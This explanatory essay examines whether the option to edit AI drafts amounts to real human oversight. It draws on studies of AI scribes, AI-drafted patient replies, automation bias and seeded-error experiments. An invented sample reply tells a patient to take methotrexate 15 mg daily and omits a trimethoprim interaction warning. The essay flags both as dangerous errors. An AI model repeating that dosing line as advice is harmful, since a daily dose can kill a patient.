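# Does the option to edit AI drafts give people real oversight of the content?

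## What would count as real oversight of an AI draft?

An AI draft is text that a language model writes and that a person may accept, edit or reject before using it. People use these drafts for everyday email, medical notes and doctors' replies to patients. The software normally requires a person to send the message or sign the note, and lets them change any word first. This is usually called having a human in the loop, because nothing takes effect until a person acts. Organisations and lawmakers often treat that step as oversight of the content. It may be, but the person may also just be pressing a key, and an observer would find it hard to tell the difference.

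### Three ways of writing with a model

The lightest form of AI drafting is autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as a person types. Gmail's Smart Compose, for example, is on by default, and pressing Tab accepts its suggestion, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. Someone who types "see you on" and is offered "Monday" usually already knows whether Monday is right.

A whole draft gives the user more to approve. Gmail's "Help me write" produces a complete email from a short prompt. Since the changes in Google's *Improvements to Help me write in Gmail* (2026), it can also pull facts from the user's files and earlier messages and imitate the user's tone. The email may contain details the sender has never looked up, in something close to the sender's voice. Hospitals also give doctors whole drafts. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies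 Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied doctors at UC San Diego Health who saw a drafted reply beside many patient messages, usually within a minute of the message's arrival. They could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

In the remaining arrangement, the person writes first and the model rewrites. Apple builds this into its Writing Tools. The Proofread command underlines every change it makes to the selected text and offers an explanation for each, and a Revert button restores the original.

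These three differ in how much the person had worked out before seeing the model's text. The user of Apple's tool can compare its output with their own version, but the doctor who clicks "Start with Draft" may not have one, so a whole draft is the hardest of the three to oversee.

### What the option to edit leaves out

Suppose a patient, Anna, takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Her prescription is for 15 mg once a week. She writes to ask her doctor how to take the new tablets, and mentions in passing that a walk-in clinic has just put her on trimethoprim for a bladder infection. The model drafts this (invented) reply:

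> Hello Anna, I'm so glad your joints are feeling better! Please continue taking methotrexate 15 mg once a day, along with your folic acid. I hope the bladder infection clears up soon. Please don't hesitate to reach out with any further questions.

The dose in the draft is seven times too high, and taking methotrexate daily can kill. The draft also doesn't warn Anna against taking trimethoprim with methotrexate. Together they can suppress the bone marrow, so she needs to know immediately. Her doctor can correct both errors.

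The doctor's freedom to edit is real, because Anna will read whatever the doctor types. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) warns against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. The edit box, by contrast, gives the doctor what the paper calls causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference. But an overseer also needs epistemic access (knowing enough to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control (being able to stay focused on the task and follow through) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). The edit box provides none of these three. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring, which is noticing that something is wrong, from intervention, which is being able to change it. Editing software provides only the means to intervene.

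The option to edit may even weaken monitoring a little. In the interviews behind *Reactive Writers* (2026), many people who wrote with AI suggestions described them as template text they could always modify later, and this seemed to make them more willing to accept the suggestions. The evidence is qualitative, so it can't show how large the effect is, but it is a problem for the view that being able to edit is the safeguard.

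For a person with a draft on the screen, real oversight comes down to some fairly practical conditions.

The editor needs knowledge that does not come from the draft. A careful proofreader would pass "once a day" in Anna's reply because nothing in the wording shows that it is wrong. The doctor has to know from memory or the chart that the dose is weekly. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection regulators, says that an overseer must have access to all the information relevant to the decision. Tai-Seale and colleagues print a real exchange in which the doctor relied on information that was not in the draft. A patient had written that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose of a medicine available, and the model's draft offered a new prescription for it. The doctor had heard from the pharmacy that this dose could not be split, and wrote back with a worry about its strength and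 a question about side effects.

The editor must also be able to spot the error, which takes more than knowing the relevant facts. People who know that methotrexate is a weekly drug regularly miss the word "day" in the middle of a friendly paragraph.

Real oversight also takes time. With drafts switched on, the San Diego doctors spent a median of about half a minute reading before they began a reply, and a little over a minute between beginning the reply and sending it. That is plenty of time to read Anna's 42 words, but it may not be enough to open her medication list. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises privacy in the EU's own institutions, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that overseers have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review.

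A senior doctor seems to have clear authority to change or reject an AI draft, but a customer-service agent with an hourly target and a manager who likes the standard wording has less. The EDPS notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people may also have authority but be afraid to use it, because they expect trouble if they override the system and it turns out to be right. Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through to avoid the paperwork.

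Finally, the editor has to use their authority. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the decisions, as opposed to a "procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for systems whose human operators accept the output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a risk-scoring tool at Durham Constabulary in England, where officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but often followed the score. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, because officers who checked every score would also often agree with an accurate tool. A log of approvals doesn't show whether they checked.

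European law covers much of this list. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. An ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the rules start to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III on 2 December 2027. Nearly all of Article 14 concerns what overseers must be able to do. It requires them to actually check the output only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

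### How an editor goes wrong

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines automation bias roughly as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) quotes an older definition, in which people use automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Anna's doctor would show automation bias if she had the medication list open, saw "once weekly" there, and assumed the draft reflected a recent change.

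Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is accepting something wrong that the AI wrote, so the doctor commits one if she sends "once a day". An error of omission is failing to notice something that the AI left out or did not flag, so she commits one if Anna never hears about the trimethoprim. The terms come from research on alarms and alerts, and their meanings change slightly when they are applied to drafts. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students on prescribing software, where a commission error meant withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert and an omission error meant missing a dangerous one, for example because no alert appeared. A draft has no alerts, and nothing in the text shows where a sentence is missing. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, gives a reason why omissions may be especially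 hard to catch: the editor must recognise what is absent.

Someone who is merely tired can make either kind of error, so the evidence for automation bias is the difference in error rates with and without the software's help. The students in Lyell's experiment missed the dangerous prescription in about 49% of cases when the software offered no help, and in about 78% when it failed to flag the real danger and warned them about a harmless drug.

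Anchoring means staying close to the first version one sees, even when free to depart from it. Suppose Anna's doctor does catch the dose. She changes "day" to "week" and sends what is still a cheerful refill note. If she had started with only Anna's message, she might well have led with the antibiotic or picked up the phone. Sterz and colleagues describe the mechanism in court decisions, where a judge who sees a high risk score first becomes selectively aware of information that fits it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reports similar behaviour among novices editing AI-written audio descriptions. They made substantial changes to content, timing and style, but could still miss subtle inaccuracies or cling to the draft's wording. Anchoring does no harm when the draft is good, but it is a problem for oversight because the worst drafts need the most change.

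### Edit rate, edit distance and catch rate

Researchers can measure how seriously people edit in several ways. The edit rate is the share of drafts that a person changed at all. Edit distance is the number of characters or words changed between the draft and the final version. The catch rate is the share of drafts containing an error in which the editor removes that error.

Only the catch rate concerns errors. If Anna's doctor finds the reply gushing and deletes its opening compliment and closing line, she has cut 18 of 42 words, a large edit distance, but Anna still takes a lethal dose. If she changes only "day" to "week", the edit distance is one word and she has probably saved Anna's life. The edit rate counts both versions equally as edited. The second version still lacks the missing warning, so a study with drafts like this one has to decide whether a partial repair counts as a catch.

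Across many drafts, the share that people edit also doesn't show how many errors they catch. If five of a hundred drafts contain a serious error, an editor who adjusts the tone of eighty and never checks a fact has an edit rate of 80% but catches none of the errors. Another editor who changes only the five bad drafts, and fixes them, catches every error with an edit rate of 5%. Drafts with serious errors are usually a small minority, so the edit rate mostly reflects what people do to the sound ones.

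The edit rate does limit how many errors an editor can have caught, because fixing an error means changing the draft. An editor who changes two of those hundred drafts can have caught at most two of the five errors. A very low edit rate is therefore evidence of missed errors when errors are common. When nobody knows how common errors are, a low rate can have causes other than careless review. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), scientists made fewer edits to AI-written abstracts than to human ones, mainly because of features of the text such as its readability.

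Edit distance also doesn't show what was changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* criticizes earlier evaluations of AI-drafted medical notes on these grounds, since they gave only a total similarity score for each note. Yet *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that edit distance and message length are commonly used to describe how clinicians handle AI replies. Edit distance is attractive because a computer can calculate it from two versions of a text. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong, so either experts must review every draft or researchers must add seeded errors, which are mistakes placed in the output on purpose. The EDPS checklist lists error detection rate and override frequency as separate indicators.

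The catch rate is not enough on its own, because an editor who distrusts everything and rewrites every sentence will remove all the errors along with many true statements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses checking with signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory compares hits (real errors corrected) with false alarms (correct text changed). Good checkers have many hits and few false alarms, while someone who simply edits more will tend to have more of both.

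### Two answers

Defenders of the editing step reasonably say that it catches errors and keeps a person responsible. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after humans reviewed speech-recognition medical notes. Misheard words are probably easier to catch than a language model's plausible inventions, but that is a very large drop. People also bring context that the model lacks. In another of the San Diego examples, the draft mentioned a possible x-ray for a patient's sore elbow. The doctor kept one sentence of the draft and replaced the advice with her own view that an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. A person whose name is on the message also has a reason to read it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician in this role as the "final filter", ideally combining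 the efficiency of AI with human judgement.

Sceptics say that the review step mainly puts a human name on model output. AHRQ itself says the ideal assumes that people review effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported a simulation in which all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Sceptics add that the name makes a draft look reviewed whether or not the doctor has read it. In San Diego, the software by default put a line in each draft stating that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it, before the doctor had changed a word. The EDPS warns against using a human in the loop to deflect accountability for what a system does, and Sterz and colleagues report the concern that oversight serves to legitimise imperfect systems.

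Much of the disagreement is over the word "responsible". An employer can hold Anna's doctor to account for a reply whether or not she read it. Sterz and colleagues set stricter conditions for moral responsibility, which they warn against confusing with legal responsibility. The person must have had the power to prevent the harm, enough knowledge of the situation, and control over her own actions. A doctor who could not have known about the trimethoprim would take the blame for harm she could not have prevented. Defenders can fairly answer that this doctor could have known, because Anna mentioned the drug in her message. Whether busy doctors do look, and how often they find the error when they do, are empirical questions.

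## How much do people change AI drafts?

Doctors usually change a small part of an AI-drafted medical note, but they discard most AI-drafted replies to patients. Most of the detailed evidence comes from hospitals, whose record systems can keep both the draft and the version the doctor signed or sent. People elsewhere may edit less. In one experiment with political paragraphs, writers changed only 23% of the drafts.

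### Notes of medical visits

An ambient AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. Thirty-one physicians volunteered to use a scribe in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes for them. Scribes have probably improved since then, so the exact figures may not hold today. But the pilot includes a measure of editing effort, which *For the record* points out is uncommon for these tools, as well as ratings of the drafts' errors.

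Because of technical problems, figures on editing were available for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note, and between 2.5% and 21.9% in the middle half of the notes. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for the lightest editor to 69.3% for the heaviest.

The company that supplied the scribe calculated these percentages. It counts every word the physician added, deleted or substituted, and divides the total by the number of words in the final note. Suppose the scribe drafts a 300-word note of Anna's next visit and records her methotrexate as "15 mg daily". Her doctor changes 27 words for style, such as "says" to "reports". The edit rate is 27/300, or 9%, which is the pilot's median, but the note still has the dangerous dose. If the doctor instead fixes the dose by changing "daily" to "weekly"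 and signs, the edit rate is 1/300, or about 0.3%, which would put the note among the least-edited quarter in the pilot.

The formula also counts words the doctor added and divides by the length of the final note, so the result is not the percentage of AI-generated words changed, as Taylor and colleagues describe it. A doctor who keeps all 250 words of a draft and adds 50 scores 17% without changing any of the model's text. Cutting a 400-word draft to 200 words, with no other edits, gives a score of 100%, even though the model wrote every word of the note the doctor signed.

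The physicians also rated 356 of the drafts for errors. In a short survey, they reported whether a draft left out something they would have included, contained something made up, wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit, or showed bias that might lead to unfair treatment. Omissions were the most common problem, in 18% of the drafts, and 11.5% contained something made up. Most errors were mild or moderate, such as an irrelevant remark about whether the patient could use a computer. But 19 of the drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that the physician thought posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft added an unplanned instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Another wrongly stated that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

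The pilot doesn't show whether physicians, who changed 9% of the words, caught the serious errors in 5.3% of the notes. The edit figures cover 960 notes and the ratings cover 356, and Taylor and colleagues had not yet linked the two, so there is no record of what happened to the 19 drafts with serious errors. If serious errors were equally common among the 960 notes, about 51 of those notes had one. Physicians edited 817 of the 960, so they could have fixed all 51, or fixed none of them and adjusted the wording elsewhere.

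Another problem with the error figure is that it depends on the physicians' attention, which is itself in question. If a physician overlooked a wrong dose while rating a draft, the draft was recorded as sound. The 5.3% includes only the errors that physicians noticed when surveyed about errors, typically about four hours after the visit. An independent reviewer with a recording of the visit might have found more errors, and might also have considered some of the 19 less serious, since each physician judged severity alone.

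In the pilot, some doctors edited heavily even though they rated their drafts highly. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave the top quality score to all 26 notes they rated. Yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in their 21 notes with edit figures, compared with 8% for the family doctors, who rated some of their drafts much lower. Only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part, so one person with firm views on style could account for the difference. Even so, a hospital that judged the drafts by how much doctors changed them would have concluded that these specialists got the worst ones.

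### What doctors change in a note

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzes edits to 200 notes by 73 clinicians at UC Irvine's health system. A program marked the differences between each AI draft and the final version, and eight coders sorted 713 "edit units", each the smallest run of sentences that contained a change. Procedures, tests and lab orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, with some units counted in more than one category. Only 7.2% swapped everyday words for medical jargon or the reverse, and 3.1% changed how warm or polite the note was.

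Those numbers support the case for the editing step, since doctors who were only tidying the prose would not have produced them. Some of the edits appear to have corrected important errors. Clinicians changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg, and corrected a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. One draft listed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, but the final note listed a suspected drug reaction and a negative test for muscle inflammation.

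But not every medication edit corrects an error. The category also includes replacing the brand name Lexapro with escitalopram, which is the same drug, or adding a dose that never came up in the conversation. The researchers had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. They sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages describe edits and can't be converted into shares of all notes. Medication came up in 27.3% of the edit units, but that does not mean doctors fixed the medication in 27.3% of the notes. The sample also can't be used to determine how many notes went unedited or how many errors remained in the edited ones.

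Doctors' explanations suggest that much of this editing would happen even if the drafts were accurate. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at UC Irvine, nearly all of them frequent users of the scribe. Seventeen talked about correcting mistakes to protect the record, 25 about billing, coding and legal requirements, and 26 about making the note professional in tone and quick to review. These counts show how many clinicians raised each reason, which may differ from how often they act on it.

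Some drafts contained alarming mistakes, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. But clinicians also described adding treatment options they had discussed and rejected, because the time spent on them justifies the bill. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Someone reading that edit later could not tell whether the doctor was correcting an overconfident draft or protecting herself, and she may well have been doing both.

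The amount of text that clinicians remove also varies between hospitals. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) covers 62,811 sections of notes from UC Irvine. Clinicians deleted an average of about 3.4 sentences per section, added 2.6 and replaced 0.8. The analysis left out sections with no final text, which may include drafts that clinicians discarded entirely, so they could have deleted more than these figures show.

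The doctors in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* edited quite differently. Twenty of them used a scribe for 248 notes, and the median draft was 168 words. They added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero, so in at least half the notes the doctor took nothing out. Any invented statement in those drafts is still in the signed note, though the doctor may have qualified it in the words she added. Adding text can repair omissions, which the UC Davis ratings suggest are the most common fault, but it is hard to correct a false statement without deleting anything.

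How much a person edits seems to depend partly on habit. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), Cho, Guo and colleagues sorted 207 UC Irvine clinicians by how they treated their drafts. They classed 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy editors, who seemed to restructure the drafts wholesale. The other four showed no changes in any section. These profiles did not differ significantly between specialty groups, so a clinician's field doesn't seem to explain them.

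Cho and colleagues measured change by counting everyday and medical terms before and after editing, a method that would miss a correction from 15 mg to 10 mg. The four clinicians recorded as changing nothing may therefore have made such corrections, or they may have approved the drafts without checking them. The counts show that most editing was shortening. Everyday terms fell by 28% and medical terms by 29%, and only about 1% of the deleted everyday terms were replaced directly with medical equivalents, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension".

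### Replies to patients

Doctors first decide whether to use an AI-drafted reply at all, and they usually don't. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found seven studies of AI drafts in working hospital inboxes, all using GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In three of the pilots, clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, use rose to 35.8% in a follow-up period, after nurses had joined the physicians.

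In the same pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no change. If the 17.5% and the 2.6% are both shares of all drafts offered, clinicians sent roughly one in seven of the drafts they used more or less as the model wrote them, and rewrote the rest to some degree. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which also covers more recent work, likewise reports that adoption is low and that drafts almost always need editing before they are sent.

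"Use" has a narrow meaning in these studies. The 20% comes from a five-week pilot with 162 clinicians at Stanford in 2023, described in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). A draft counted as used when a clinician clicked "start with draft" instead of opening a blank reply, whether the clinician then sent the whole draft or deleted everything but the greeting.

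The 20% is also an average over people, so a clinician who wrote five replies counts as much as one who wrote two hundred. Across all replies with an available draft, clinicians started from the draft in only about 14%. Primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts on average, and primary care nurses used 11%. The pharmacists were also much happier with the tool, so some of this variation probably reflects how well the drafts suited the work.

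A larger study at NYU found a similar level of use. According to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, clinicians chose to start from 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for replies written from scratch. In many cases, though, reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts cancelled out the time saved.

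These low usage rates are fairly good news for oversight, because rejecting drafts is part of an overseer's job. If Anna's doctor reads the draft about methotrexate, decides it is useless and writes her own reply, she keeps the "once a day" error from reaching Anna, just as she would by correcting it. She is also less likely to be influenced by the draft's omission of the trimethoprim. An edit rate that covers only the drafts people used leaves out all of these rejections, and most drafts went unused in every one of these pilots.

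Some clinicians may also reject drafts without reading them, by clicking "start blank reply" out of habit. The draft then does no harm, but nobody has reviewed it. The timing data are mixed on how common this is. In the San Diego trial, doctors spent significantly longer reading once they had drafts, which suggests that many of them did look. The time they spent replying did not fall, and their replies got longer. At Stanford, the average reading time rose by about seven seconds, which could easily be chance.

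Many of the rejected drafts were probably fine. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a simulation in which reviewers considered 58% of GPT-4's replies acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Simulated messages may be easier to answer than real ones, but 58% is still far higher than the 2.6% of drafts that doctors sent nearly unchanged. Unsafe drafts can account for only a small part of that difference.

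### Estimating edits from doctors' own replies

Another explanation for the gap, offered by a study from Dartmouth, is that doctors disagree with each other about what to write. No doctor in the study edited an AI draft to answer a patient. According to the paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), the hospital network was not yet using AI models to draft live messages. Dartmouth's news story about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026), carries a warning that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians, but about 144,000 of those served as training data, and the evaluation sets contained 700 messages.

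Seegmiller and colleagues instead estimated how much clinicians would have to edit. They had a model draft a reply to a message that a clinician had already answered without AI. A second model then checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as content the clinician would have to add, and anything left over in the draft counted as content the clinician would have to delete.

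Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and two of them match. The clinician would have to delete eight sentences and add two, which makes ten changes. Deleting the entire draft and typing the entire reply would take fourteen. The draft has saved four changes out of fourteen, or 29%. This is the paper's main score, called edit-F1. (Formally, it is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, here 2/10, and the share of the reply that the draft already covers, here 2/4.)

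The best models scored 25% to 26%, which the paper describes as the expected reduction in clinicians' edits. The baseline is a doctor who deletes the draft and then writes a reply. In the example, a doctor who clicks "start blank reply" writes only four sentences and deletes nothing. So a draft can score well above zero and still take longer to edit than a reply takes to write from scratch, even without counting reading time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in Dartmouth's story that physicians would need to edit less than 30% of the content to benefit substantially.

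The most useful result for judging edit rates comes from comparing clinicians with each other. Three clinicians each replied to the same 40 messages, and Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another. It scored 24%, which means a colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the best AI draft. That doesn't mean the colleague was wrong three-quarters of the time, because clinicians differ in what they think is worth telling a patient. Some leave out advice on what to do if things get worse because they think it burdens the patient more than it helps. When a doctor rewrites most of an AI draft, much of the rewriting may reflect similar differences in judgment.

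Some of the differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter medically. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models with only minimal instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their replies, compared with 34% for the clinicians. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI reply suggested that the medicine might require some changes in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

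The same example shows why the Dartmouth method probably overestimates how much people would edit. The method assumes that a doctor changes the draft until it matches what she would have written on her own. In practice, editors keep sentences they would never have written but don't mind, as the San Diego doctors did with the model's pleasantries. A doctor who would have asked about pregnancy might find the advice about diet reasonable and send it. The Dartmouth team has left measuring the time doctors spend editing for future work.

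### What a low edit rate can mean

A low edit rate may mean that the drafts are good. At UC Davis, physicians found nothing of concern in 68% of the drafts they rated, but left only 14.9% of notes unedited. The two figures come from different sets of notes, but if they are roughly right for the whole pilot, physicians edited most of the drafts that raised no concerns. In that case, an unedited note gives little reason to suspect that the physician didn't check it.

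A doctor may have a low edit rate because the drafts are good or because she signs them without reading. Both can be true of the same doctor. If the drafts are usually good, she has less to correct and may also stop reading them closely. Her edit rate then falls for both reasons, and we can't tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

Timing can sometimes show whether a doctor read a draft before signing it. The emergency department study estimated that reading its 44,589 words of AI text would take 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed a 300-word note takes 75 seconds, so a doctor who opens and signs one in ten seconds has not read it properly. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. But a long delay before signing is only weak evidence that the doctor read carefully, since the doctor may have been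 on the phone.

Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes doctors edit heavily and how many they don't edit at all, as an early sign that doctors have become less vigilant. This takes little extra work because the software already collects the data, and a sudden change would be a good reason to look more closely. But if the share of unedited notes doubles in the month after a software update, the hospital has to compare a sample of those notes with what was said in the visit to find out whether the drafts got better or the doctors stopped reading them.

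## How often do editors catch serious errors in AI output?

How often editors catch serious errors depends a great deal on the error. Human review seems to have fixed nearly nine in ten of the dictated medical notes that had a serious mistake, but only one of 13 beginners corrected a wrong angle in an AI-written description of an origami video. People tend to catch mistakes that clash with what they already know, but they do much worse when they would have to stop reading and check.

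### Planting errors on purpose

A hospital can count the errors its doctors correct but not the ones they miss, because a missed error looks like any other sentence in the signed note. Surveys like the one at UC Davis also record only the errors that physicians notice.

A seeded-error study can measure the catch rate because the researchers know how many errors they planted. They give the output to people to use or edit, then count the errors that remain. Suppose 20 doctors each edit ten drafts, and two of each doctor's drafts contain a wrong dose, for a total of 40 errors. If 12 errors remain when the doctors send the drafts, the catch rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%.

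When the task is hard, researchers also need a comparison group that works on the same cases without the planted errors. Doctors misdiagnose some cases even without AI, and without a comparison group, researchers would attribute those mistakes to the AI too.

In seeded-error studies, participants usually see far more errors than they would at work, which may make them more alert. They also know that no patient will suffer if they miss one, which may make them less careful. And because the researchers choose the errors, they can raise or lower the catch rate by choosing easy or hard ones. So a seeded-error study is good evidence that people miss a certain kind of mistake, but much weaker evidence of how often they miss mistakes in general.

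### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Two of the clearest seeded-error studies in medicine tested advice on a decision. The more recent is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint of a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues that NEJM AI published in May 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

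Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Those averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those three cases as the other group did, their top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of them may never have seen an error, because reading the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who read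 a wrong recommendation probably did worse than 62%, though many must still have reached the right answer.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. We therefore can't tell how much the course helped, if at all. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the physicians had twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than the San Diego doctors spent on a patient's message.

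Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects in an earlier experiment, which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

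The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare radiologists' scores after wrong suggestions with their scores after right ones, and don't show how they would have scored without any suggestion. Right suggestions presumably raised the beginners' scores, so only part of their 60-point drop is harm from the wrong ones. Choosing a wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer, since neighbouring categories can differ only in degree of suspicion. Sánchez notes that a system that is wrong 12 times in 40 is far worse than those in clinical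 use. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

Both studies planted errors of commission. The closest equivalent for omissions is a 2026 eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the baseline is people working alone, the drop measures harm directly. The readers had the same images both times and seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

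Results look better in a study from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* (2023), a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research on electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians rejected the wrong reading in about three-quarters of cases. The errors they missed led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners in 10% of cases.

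### From advice to prose

It isn't clear how much of this applies to Anna's doctor. Her task is easier in some ways, because the wrong dose is in plain view and she can check it against one line of the chart, whereas a radiologist who doubts a BI-RADS category has only her own judgement to rely on. But the radiologist knows what to check, because each image has one category. A draft reply may contain a dozen claims, nearly all of them fine, and its editor has to work out which one to doubt.

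The diagnostic studies also required radiologists to commit to their own answer to finish a case, whereas an editor can send an AI draft without changing anything. This is a reason to expect editors to catch a smaller share of errors, although I know of no experiment that isolates this effect.

The Qazi trial is closer to editing than the mammography experiment is, since the physicians were reading fluent text from a language model, but I would not apply its 62%, or any of Dratsch's percentages, to drafts. The finding that trained people can accept wrong output even with the evidence in front of them does apply. This may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly when the researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert, so a draft from a trusted colleague might mislead them just as much.

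### Errors in drafts

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients. They wrote some replies by hand and produced others by editing a GPT-4 draft. The study found that 58% of GPT-4's drafts were fit to send unedited. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 7.7% of the drafts were unsafe, and Hu and colleagues describe the risk from these as severe harm or death.

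The 7.7% is the share of drafts that were dangerous before editing. It does not measure how many of those drafts the physicians made safe.

The simulation shows that GPT-4's drafts shaped the physicians' replies. Replies that physicians wrote themselves differed significantly in content from the drafts, and also differed from the edited replies. The edited replies were closer to the drafts, longer than the ones physicians wrote themselves, and more alike from one physician to the next.

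That could do harm because the drafts' problems went beyond style. GPT-4's errors tended to concern how urgent a situation was, and its drafts gave patients more education and fewer direct instructions than the physicians did. An editor can improve the wording of such a draft and still send the wrong message.

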